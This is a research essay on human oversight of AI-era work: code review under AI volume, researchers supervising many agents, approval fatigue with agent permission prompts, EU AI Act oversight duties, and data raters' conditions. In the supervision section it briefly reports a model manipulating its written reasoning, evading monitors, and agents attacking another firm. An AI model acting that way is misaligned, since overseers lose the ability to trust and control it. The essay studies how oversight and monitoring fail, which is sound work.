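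Evidence from other projects is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that merging without review is rare in public GitHub projects and has become less common for changes written by agents, though those changes still merge faster than human-written ones. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared projects before and after AI reviewers arrived. In two groups of projects, review time fell by 2.5 and 4.5 days per thousand lines of code. A third group showed no significant change in speed but more signs of poor reviewing practice, mostly because the same reviewer kept getting the work. Time per thousand lines can also mislead, because it falls when AI makes changes longer, even if each review takes as many days as before.

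### Faults that reverts and bug reports miss

None of these studies directly counts the errors that reviewers missed. He and colleagues rely mainly on reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts should rise if reviewers are missing many more faults. At the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, because reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature within two weeks of merging AI-written code. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they don't rule out slower damage.

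A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than patch it. A security hole that nobody has found yet doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to change next year. Developers may also find it easier to ask an AI tool for a patch than to undo a change that others have already built on.

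Some faults take months to appear. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft shipped in July 2026 to servers in front of its office software, with a bug that could make the servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The fix was in use worldwide for more than three months before the outage in November. Microsoft says AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but a bug like this would have passed any two-week check.

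Delays like that also distort the revert rate when volume is growing. The company's pull requests grew by about 9% a month on average. If a typical fault took three months to surface, each month's reverts would undo changes merged when volume was about a fifth lower. Dividing those reverts by the current number of pull requests would make the fault rate look about a fifth lower than it was.

In the company's data, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, which could be a warning. He and his colleagues can't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. Old bugs are a plausible explanation because many firms have deliberately used AI to work through their bug backlogs as lower-risk work, according to Jellyfish. New bugs would mean that review had let more errors through.

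Bug reports, which Chen and Stratton use, have similar problems. Someone has to find a bug and report it, and a misaligned button counts as much as a failed payment system. A stable number of bug reports is evidence that review hasn't broken down everywhere, but it is little help in detecting rare, severe failures, because a few of those would hardly change the total.

The choice of denominator can reverse the result. In the Faros data, bugs rose by 9%, which looks like worse quality, but those teams also merged 98% more pull requests, so bugs per pull request fell by about 45%. Users experience the total number of bugs, while a manager who wants to know whether reviewers have become less accurate needs the share of errors they missed. A simple count of reported bugs does not provide either number.

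A company could run a better test by planting known faults in a sample of pull requests, comparing the share that reviewers catch on quiet and busy days, and removing any missed faults before release. This would measure the catch rate directly and show whether load affects it, and whether a silent approval is any evidence that the code is sound.

### Outages and the rules that followed

Outages are closer to the harm that review should prevent, but their causes are hard to establish. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on research suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages as a result of AI code. This doesn't show that AI code fails more often than human code. If AI writes 90% of a company's changes, most outages that start with a change will involve AI code, even if that code is as good as a human's. A useful comparison would need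 the number of outages per change, and the severity of those outages, for both AI and human code.

In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, recounted by Woodruff, an engineer said that AI-generated commits had caused outages at the engineer's company and that a senior colleague now has to approve any AI-generated code. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, describes a narrower rule at another firm, where a senior engineer must sign off on junior engineers' AI-assisted changes.

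These rules make it more likely that someone with experience looks at a risky change. They also send the extra work to the people who are hardest to replace, without guaranteeing that those people will have time to read the changes. A senior engineer with too many mandatory approvals has the same reasons to approve silently as anyone else. Such rules could also explain part of the slowdown that Chen and Stratton measured. If a firm tightens its approval policy after adopting agents, reviews will take longer even when the code hasn't got worse.

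Several prominent outages in November 2026 led to speculation about AI-written code. On 12 November, Microsoft's office services failed for about a day, and on 13 November the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights for more than four hours. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either failure to AI. In both cases a routine change caused a problem that safeguards didn't catch. Ordinary human-written changes can therefore get past review too, which makes it harder to blame AI for a failure just because a company uses it.

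AI did contribute to some other outages. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that technical teams have been rushing to patch security flaws that AI found, and that some of the patches caused systems to fail. A reviewer with unlimited time might have caught some of those errors, but teams can't wait long to patch a known security flaw.

### Can AI reviewers take over some of the reading?

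There are good reasons to let AI do some of the checking. An AI reviewer can read every change, doesn't get tired and can respond within seconds. If it removes simple mistakes, people can concentrate on whether the change makes sense. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study at a large multinational company, found that AI does help clear up low-level problems. He and colleagues' revert figures are also consistent with AI review working reasonably well, since the company they studied moved much of its checking to machines without an obvious rise in short-term failures.

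That company's coverage figures can be used to estimate how good an AI reviewer would need to be. Suppose a human review catches half of the serious errors in a change, and AI is equally likely to review a change whether or not a person has. Out of every 100 serious errors, people would have caught about 45 in early 2025 and 34 in April 2026, and AI has to make up the difference. If the AI's misses are unrelated to people's, it can also catch errors that a human reviewer overlooked, and a catch rate of about 23% is enough. If it finds only errors that a person would also have found, it helps only where no person looked, and it needs a catch rate of about 42%, close to the human rate of 50%.

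So even a mediocre AI reviewer could keep up the overall catch rate if it notices different things from people. The calculation assumes that human reviewers stay as careful as before, but the rise in silent approvals makes that doubtful. A reviewer who sees that a bot has found no problems may read less closely, much as radiologists may relax over a scan with a low risk score. With 3.1 times as many changes, even a constant catch rate would let about three times as many errors through.

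There is little evidence on what share of serious errors AI reviewers catch. He and colleagues cite two evaluations, both from 2026, as early attempts to measure this. Until there are more, the number of reviews AI performs is a poor guide to how much protection it provides.

Adoption figures can also overstate how much of the reviewing AI does. In the August version of Chen and Stratton's study, about 80% of firms used some AI review by March 2026, but AI was responsible for only 10.8% of pull requests' reviews and 23.3% of review comments. At the multinational company, people who used AI review found it no easier to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded people may have been the first to try the tools. But it suggests that adding a bot doesn't automatically relieve its users, who still have to read its comments and decide which ones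 matter.

The most worrying arrangement is for the same agent to write and review the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organizations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 14% reported clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see review as a problem. Still, it has less reason to exaggerate how often companies already use agents to review code.

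When an agent reviews its own code, the shared blind spots that Catalini and colleagues warn about are most likely, and the required catch rate is hardest to reach. A different model, or a reviewer that sees the original requirements but not the author's explanation, might make errors that are more independent of the author's, which tests could check.

It might be safer to divide the work as the Swedish trial did, with a person reading everything and AI choosing what needs a second look. But few software companies have an equivalent of the cancer registry that revealed missed tumours, and it is unclear whether AI can rank code by risk as well as Transpara ranked mammograms. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for depth of review as well as output, and track which code people no longer read.

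## People who supervise many AI agents at once

Someone who supervises AI agents reviews finished work, as a code reviewer does, but also sets the agents' tasks, answers their questions and steps in when they go wrong, often while several are running. The agents write the code and run and monitor the experiments, while the person still decides what is worth doing, notices problems and judges whether the result is right. AI companies have published much of the available data on this work because their own researchers now use agents to build the next models.

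### More agent hours than human hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own research staff, found that before June 2026, agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By the time OpenAI published a second report in November, the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours of running time a day, or an average of nearly two agents running at once per researcher if they ran around the clock, and nearly six if they ran only during an eight-hour day.

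These averages hide big differences between researchers. In August, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by October the median had risen to $2,400 and the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. Even so, by November more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. OpenAI's September figures on these peaks included subagents, which other agents start. If the November figures do too, some researchers with four agents running may be dealing directly with only one.

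Running time also doesn't measure how much the agents achieved or how hard they were to supervise. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the August figure as three days of "research output" for every human day, but OpenAI measured effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds a full workday to the total.

### How often the agents need help

The number of times agents need help is a better guide to the supervisor's load. OpenAI estimated the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

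| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Either way, the average task became less likely to need a person. In the shorter group, 77% of tasks failed or needed help in March, compared with 54% in October.

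A researcher who delegates over 43% more of these tasks than in March will still see a larger number fail or need help. At OpenAI, agents' daily running time per researcher has risen elevenfold. Longer tasks explain some of that, but the number of tasks has very probably grown by more than 43%. OpenAI's researchers therefore seem to be dealing with more agent problems in total, even though the agents have become more reliable.

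Agents often need help even when they succeed. In the September report, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. A task counts whether it needed a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't show how much time the interventions took. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. Supervisors probably find those tasks hard to judge too, so the published rates may describe the easier part of their job.

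Agents' reliability varies a lot by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A supervisor with several agents therefore has to remember which tasks need a closer look. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine output.

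People at OpenAI still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Agents did very little high-level planning. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. This is Jones and Tonetti's argument about weak links applied to a single laboratory.

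Researchers seem willing to accept a heavier supervising load for better agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the team kept the same number of agents, each remaining person would supervise two-thirds more of them. The responses indicate how useful people find the agents, but provide little evidence of how many they can supervise well.

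### Less work for the support teams

The load has fallen for some people at OpenAI. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall. One stopped holding them and used the time to improve its systems. (Kahn wrote that several teams had stopped, but OpenAI mentions only one.)

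That is close to Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism. But a researcher who used to ask a specialist now has to judge an agent's answer, often without the specialist's knowledge, so some of the checking has moved to people less qualified to do it. OpenAI's figures show that researchers ask fewer questions, but they don't measure whether the answers researchers now get are as good.

An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company works, said that colleagues used to trade small favours, such as help with a script, and that each favour created "a little mutual awareness". Asking Anthropic's model Claude is faster but doesn't create that awareness. People who help each other also find out what their colleagues are running, so with fewer favours, people outside a project may be less likely to notice a problem with it.

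### Fewer corrections at Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet over the past year, the company's staff have corrected Claude, redirected it or taken over from it less and less often. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

The correction rate would fall if Claude were improving, as other tests suggest it was, but also if people were paying less attention. A Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, so a session with a mistake that both the engineer and the judge missed would count as a success. The falling rate is therefore weaker evidence that people no longer need to step in than that they do so less often.

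On some projects, one person can supervise a very large amount of work. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Reading 800 fixes at ten minutes each would take 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. But the engineer could also check whether the fixes were working by watching the error rate. A good measure of the result can replace a lot of reading, as long as it reflects the damage the supervisor wants to avoid. The error rate, for example, wouldn't have changed if a fix had opened a security hole.

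The same limit applied in a research project by Anthropic's agents on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week. However, the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People could use the score to supervise 800 hours of agent work with little effort, but they still had to check whether a high score reflected the progress they wanted.

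OpenAI had a similar experience with mathematics when it released a set of results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The quick withdrawal shows that checking continued after publication. The Rundown AI expects a similar checking burden if agents start to produce AI research in bulk.

One Anthropic employee described losing track on days when everything breaks for no clear reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bainbridge's plant operators were in much the same position in an emergency. The employee's remark is a single comment that the company chose to publish, so it can't show how common the problem is.

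### Eight months inside one company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business, studied how this kind of work affects people. From April to December 2025, they followed a US technology company whose roughly 200 employees had broad access to generative AI. Ye regularly watched people work and attended meetings on site, and the researchers did more than 40 interviews across different parts of the company. Ye told Laura Counts, a writer at Haas, that they had started without a hypothesis about whether AI would reduce work or add to it.

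Researchers found that AI intensified work in three ways. Employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They worked during former breaks, for instance by sending a prompt at lunch or in the evening. They also juggled more tasks at once, running AI in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings, and some ran several agents at the same time.

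The third change is the most relevant to supervision. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026) quotes the researchers' *Harvard Business Review* article, which describes "a continual switching of attention, frequent checking of AI outputs" and more and more open tasks. People felt they had a partner, which gave them a sense of momentum. When they looked back over a longer period, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. Willison, a software developer, reports a similar experience. After working on two or three projects in parallel for an hour or two, he finds his mental energy for the day almost gone.

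Nobody had ordered these employees to do more, whereas Amazon's pickers had targets to meet. Ye expects the pressure to become less voluntary because managers come to treat the extra output as normal.

The study gives a detailed picture of how work can intensify, but it covers one company and has no comparison group. If the company was growing or facing a deadline, people might have worked longer hours anyway. Employees with good access to AI may also have been more enthusiastic about it than most people. The findings came out while the research was still in progress, and the observations ended before the large increases in agent use at OpenAI in 2026.

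It also provides more evidence about people's load than about the quality of their work. Ye warned that constant switching and less recovery can impair judgment and increase errors. The strain people described makes that plausible, but testing it would require counting their mistakes.

Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies set deliberate limits on how people work with AI. Companies could protect periods of uninterrupted work, make time for colleagues to talk, and pause before a major decision so that someone can raise a counterargument. They could also deal with non-urgent AI output in batches. If six agents each finish four tasks at different times in a day, they can interrupt their supervisor 24 times. Checking the results at four fixed times would reduce this to four. But batching is much less useful when an agent can't continue until someone answers it.

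### How users approve an agent's actions

An agent often has to stop for permission. Before it runs a command, changes a file or sends something over the internet, the software can pause it and show the proposed action to the user, who approves or refuses it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, explains that Claude Code asks about each action by default. Users can change the settings so that Claude stops asking.

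Users approve about 93% of these requests, according to *The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. A rate that high could mean that users approve requests without checking them, or that most requests are safe. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A supervisor who refuses 9 of the dangerous requests and 61 safe ones has the same 93% approval rate as a supervisor who refuses 1 dangerous request and 69 safe ones. To tell the two supervisors apart, a company would need to know which requests were dangerous.

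People's habits change as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarizes the Anthropic study, gives these figures:

| Behaviour in Claude Code | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude may act without asking | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% | About 9% |

A turn runs from a user's message until Claude stops working. In the first row, new users had fewer than 50 previous sessions and experienced users had at least 750.

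*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* interprets this as a change in method, with experienced users letting Claude work and intervening when needed instead of reviewing each action. This is a reasonable reading of two trends that otherwise seem to conflict. Still, people who dislike autonomous agents may have given up on the tool before their 750th session, so the figures may partly reflect who stayed. Some users may also have wanted the agent to work independently from the start but learned only later how to change the settings.

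The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model release, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust contributed, along with better models. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so most of the time users could still check in very often.

### Attention after many requests

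Older experiments on other tasks suggest how the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe could develop. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with more repetitions. Warnings that changed in appearance held people's attention better.

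Dangerous requests may also be harder to catch when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. A supervisor's targets are similarly rare if nearly every request from an agent is harmless. These percentages probably don't apply directly to approving commands, which takes more thought than spotting an object. But they suggest that a supervisor could get worse at catching dangerous requests as agents become safer, because there would be fewer to find.

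Limited time adds to both problems. If each agent asks for permission ten times an hour and a proper check takes one minute, checking six agents' requests takes up the supervisor's whole hour. With twelve agents, the supervisor can keep them all running only by spending 30 seconds or less on each request.

An agent that is waiting for an answer can't send more requests, so this queue doesn't keep growing as a code reviewer's can. The agents sit idle instead, which the supervisor notices immediately, whereas the harm from a hurried approval takes longer to notice. Beyond a certain number of agents, the log still shows that a person authorized the action, but nobody has properly judged it. Such a log could be worse than none if it leads a company to believe that it can safely give the agents more access.

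### Asking less often

Fewer requests could therefore improve oversight, if the remaining ones cover the decisions that matter. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had to make only one decision, with test results available, before the fix affected a live system. Approving each diagnostic command would have taken far longer and probably wouldn't have made the final decision any safer.

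Software can also screen the requests first. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani, describes a feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that gives some final approvals to a separate reviewer agent. Whether this rerouting helps depends partly on how carefully the person was checking before.

In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and a hurried supervisor who sees them all might catch 3. If a screening agent sends the supervisor only 50 requests, including 8 of the dangerous ones, checking them at a minute each takes less than an hour instead of nearly 17 hours. About one in six is now dangerous, which should also make it easier to stay alert. A supervisor who catches 90% of those 8 stops about 7 of the original 10. But a supervisor careful enough to catch 8 without screening would do slightly worse with it. The other two dangerous requests also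 go ahead without any person seeing them, and they may be the ones that look most routine.

The rise in interruptions among experienced users gives this approach some support, but it is weak evidence about safety. People interrupt agents for many reasons, such as changing their minds or disliking the writing style, and even experienced users let 91% of turns run without interruption. Interrupting also works only if the user notices the problem before the action finishes. A user can stop a long research task that has gone in the wrong direction, but not a command that deletes the only copy of a file in under a second. Irreversible actions need approval beforehand, however experienced the user is.

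Interventions don't always help, either. Anthropic selected 129 moments in which one of its researchers had led a session off course, and had several models propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of them. In 127 other moments, selected because the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Neither figure describes an average intervention, but together they suggest that when people step in matters more than how often.

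Supervisors may also find each intervention harder to judge. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the company was losing its ability to rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to Kahn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manipulate this reasoning, and models sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Without reliable written reasoning, a supervisor would have to work out an agent's intentions from its actions alone. OpenAI had paused some training that summer after its agents attacked another firm. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

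That makes it more important to find out how well supervision works. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed regularly publishing figures on how well people oversee its agents' actions, and planned to let outside evaluators monitor them. The share of actions approved by a human would be a poor measure, since it can reach 100% even if nobody reads the requests. Planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as faults can be planted to test code reviewers, would show how many the staff catch.

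### What EU law assumes about the overseer

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, but this duty doesn't apply yet. Companies that provide these systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers will have to be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Organizations that use a high-risk system will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

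All of this assumes that the overseer has enough time and attention. The Act sets no general limit on how many systems one person may oversee or how many decisions they may approve in an hour. Its closest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The rule doesn't specify how long they should spend checking.

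A regulator could still find grounds to require enough staff. Oversight must be effective and suit the system's risks, autonomy and use, and "necessary support" could reasonably include colleagues to share the work. On that reading, a company that doubled the number of agents per supervisor would have to show that its oversight still worked. A narrower reading might accept a trained employee with a stop button, however many requests that employee had to handle.

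Making supervisors aware of automation bias probably won't fill the gap, since warnings didn't protect clinicians from it in the chest X-ray studies. The duty also wouldn't cover much of the supervision at AI companies. An agent that writes research code inside a laboratory probably doesn't count as a high-risk system, even when the code will train or monitor a model that millions of people use.

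## Labelers and raters who train AI models

People help train the models that AI agents run on. Some of these data workers compare a model's answers and say which is better, while others write examples for it to learn from or check its output for harmful material. Models can now do part of this work, which changes what data workers do and how hard it is.

### What data workers do

Rating answers is probably the best-known of these jobs. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked instructions to describe how OpenAI's contractors do it. A contractor reads a real conversation between a user and ChatGPT, summarizes what the user wanted, and then rates and critiques several answers from ChatGPT. One aim is to make the chatbot less likely to flatter people.

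Other data workers write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. AI companies pay professionals to write them because a computer can check whether code runs but has no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, describes one such project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each and the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

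Data workers also review harmful output. Contract raters for Google's chatbot Gemini have judged its answers to questions such as when corruption is good and flagged violent and sexual material for removal.

### What models leave for people

Developers can automate labelling in steps. At first, a model proposes a label for every item and people correct the mistakes. Once the model is reliable on some kinds of item, developers can accept its labels for those items unchecked and send people only the rest. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled text for attributes of the speaker, people still labelled everything, but an expert reviewed only a subset focused on disagreements with the model.

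Having a model handle the easy items saves time overall but makes the average remaining item harder. Suppose 1,000 items arrive, of which 800 take a person 2 minutes each and 200 take 12. Together they take 4,000 minutes, an average of 4 minutes per item. If a model handles the 800 easy ones, the total falls to 2,400 minutes, but each remaining item takes 12. A manager who keeps the old four-minute target then allows only a third of the time needed.

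Filters can concentrate disturbing material in the same way for content moderators, who decide whether content breaks a company's rules. If 5 items in 100 are disturbing and software clears 80 harmless ones, a quarter of the items left for moderators are disturbing. But a filter that deletes the worst items before anyone sees them protects moderators, so the effect depends on what the company does with the items its software is sure about.

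Some raters have been moved into content moderation, a job they didn't apply for. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, began by rating Gemini's summaries and was occasionally asked to flag extreme content. She told Varsha Bansal of the Guardian that over time she had to moderate only such content. Nobody had warned her, and she had no mental health support from her employer. Bansal doesn't say whether better filters caused the change. Her September 2025 report appears in full in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

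OpenAI's raters also see personal information that an automated filter has missed. The company uses a model to remove such information from users' conversations before contractors read them, but acknowledges that the model can overlook unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references. The instructions that Cox saw tell contractors to escalate any personal information they find.

AI feedback goes further by replacing human ratings. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compared pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness. People still rated helpfulness. Rubrics make this kind of replacement easier in specialist fields, because a model can apply one expert's checklist to thousands of answers.

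### Less time per answer at Google's contractor

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies many of Google's raters, and Bansal interviewed ten of its current and former workers. One said that about six months after she started, her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said she was first told to put quality before quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

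Some of the tasks also got harder. In December 2024, Google told contractors working on Gemini to stop skipping questions outside their expertise and instead rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One rater recently had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he said he knew nothing about. Jackson-Artis spent a day entering details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, although she was not a medical expert.

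Google replied that suppliers employ the raters and that their ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common the shorter limits were, but the complaint is not new. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by OSnews, six Google contract workers had already said that their workload grew and their tasks became more complex as the company raced to catch up with OpenAI. Some of their deadlines were as short as three minutes. Competition therefore seems a more direct cause of the pressure than automated labelling. But automation also adds pressure because a model can generate answers far faster than people can check them, and each new version needs checking again.

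Google's contractor GlobalLogic expanded its team of specialist "super raters" from 25 people in 2023 to almost 2,000, but layoffs followed in 2025. About 1,500 raters of all kinds remained afterward, according to the workers Bansal interviewed. The Nation (2025) gives a figure of 1,400. In September 2025 the company fired almost 250 people after several had complained about pay differences, according to an AFP report in Casilli (2025), *New Report by AFP*.

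### Rushed at work and short of it

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report, describes similar time pressure elsewhere. It draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. And 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Workers with grievances may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so these percentages may be too high for the industry as a whole.

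The same people often had too little work. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Someone who worked those hours at that rate and waited another eight hours unpaid would earn less than $12 for each hour at the computer.

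A data worker's supply of tasks can stop without notice. Katya (not her real name), a marketing writer, had been working on rubrics for Mercor for two days when the project paused. A manager cancelled it a few days later. Mercor then offered her a new project on a Sunday evening, with an induction 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep, according to 凤凰网.

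Insecurity about future work can raise the load even without a quota, because workers who expect the tasks to disappear have good reason to do as many as possible today. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account by someone from the television industry, quotes a statement from Mercor that contractors choose when and how much to work. That person expected 20 hours a week for two months, but got about 10 hours a week for two weeks before the project ended.

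Some firms also monitor the work closely. Katya had to install tracking software on her computer. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under European data protection law, alleging that the company's Outlier platform unlawfully surveils workers (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*).

In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association is organizing workers who label data and moderate content, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). Its proposed code of conduct includes fair pay, the right to take breaks and psychological support for workers who see harmful content. OpenAI told AFP that it takes action when contractors breach its conditions. Legal pressure can also end the jobs. Sama, a labelling firm that used to work for Meta and OpenAI, began liquidating in November 2026 and blamed lawsuits,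 according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

### Scarce specialists and replaceable raters

Pay for data work varies widely. Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings from $10 to $150 an hour, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported a much higher rate for civil rights lawyers.

| Data worker | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
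| Bilingual worker, lowest rate advertised by Mercor | $10 |
| Median in the survey of US data workers | $15 |
| Google generalist rater at GlobalLogic | From $16 |
| Google super rater at GlobalLogic | From $21 |
| Finance expert, highest rate advertised by Mercor | $150 |
| Civil rights lawyer, rate advertised by recruiters | $400 |

The highest rates in the table fit the argument that automation makes the remaining human step more valuable. Few people can write a reliable test of legal reasoning, and most of them have other well-paid work, so AI companies have to pay a lot for their time. Many more people can compare two general answers. When GlobalLogic's super raters asked for more money, the company brought in others through outside contractors. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that the original raters had earned $28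 to $32 an hour and the new ones got $18 to $22. Handloom weavers' earnings fell similarly once enough newcomers had entered the trade.

A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income. In August 2026 Mercor paid 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That would be about an hour and a half of work at the $86 average hourly rate Mercor advertised in January. Some contractors probably want only a few hours, since many have other jobs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) nevertheless describes even the best-paid specialists as expendable.

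These specialists may not stay scarce, either. A specialist who writes a rubric helps automate the judgment that made them scarce. In the US survey, 36% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. Layoffs in other professions also add to the supply of people willing to do this work. Katya, for example, applied because AI had taken over much of her previous occupation.

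### How a bad rating can reach a model

Developers commonly use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted scores. In a standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. If 90% of raters prefer A, its score is 2.2 points higher than B's.

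Careless ratings weaken this signal. If a fifth of the raters start choosing at random, the share who choose A falls to 82%, and the gap between the scores shrinks to 1.5. The chatbot still learns to prefer A, but less strongly. One saboteur among 100 raters makes even less difference, reducing the gap to 2.1.

Errors that raters share are more dangerous. Suppose B is wrong but fluent, and 60% of raters choose it because they have no time to check the facts. B now scores 0.4 points higher, so training pushes the chatbot towards confident mistakes. Collecting more such ratings makes the score more precise but doesn't correct it. Shared mistakes also make raters agree more often, which can look like a sign of quality.

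Raters may also agree because of social pressure. At GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed about an answer held consensus meetings. One worker told the Guardian that the more domineering rater would bully the other into changing their rating.

### Time limits and accuracy

Research on labelling gives some support to the raters who worried about their deadlines. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement between annotators, cites evidence that strict limits on viewing time lower performance. Long sessions without breaks make answers more variable. Paying the same amount for every task also rewards speed over accuracy, especially when some tasks are much harder than others.

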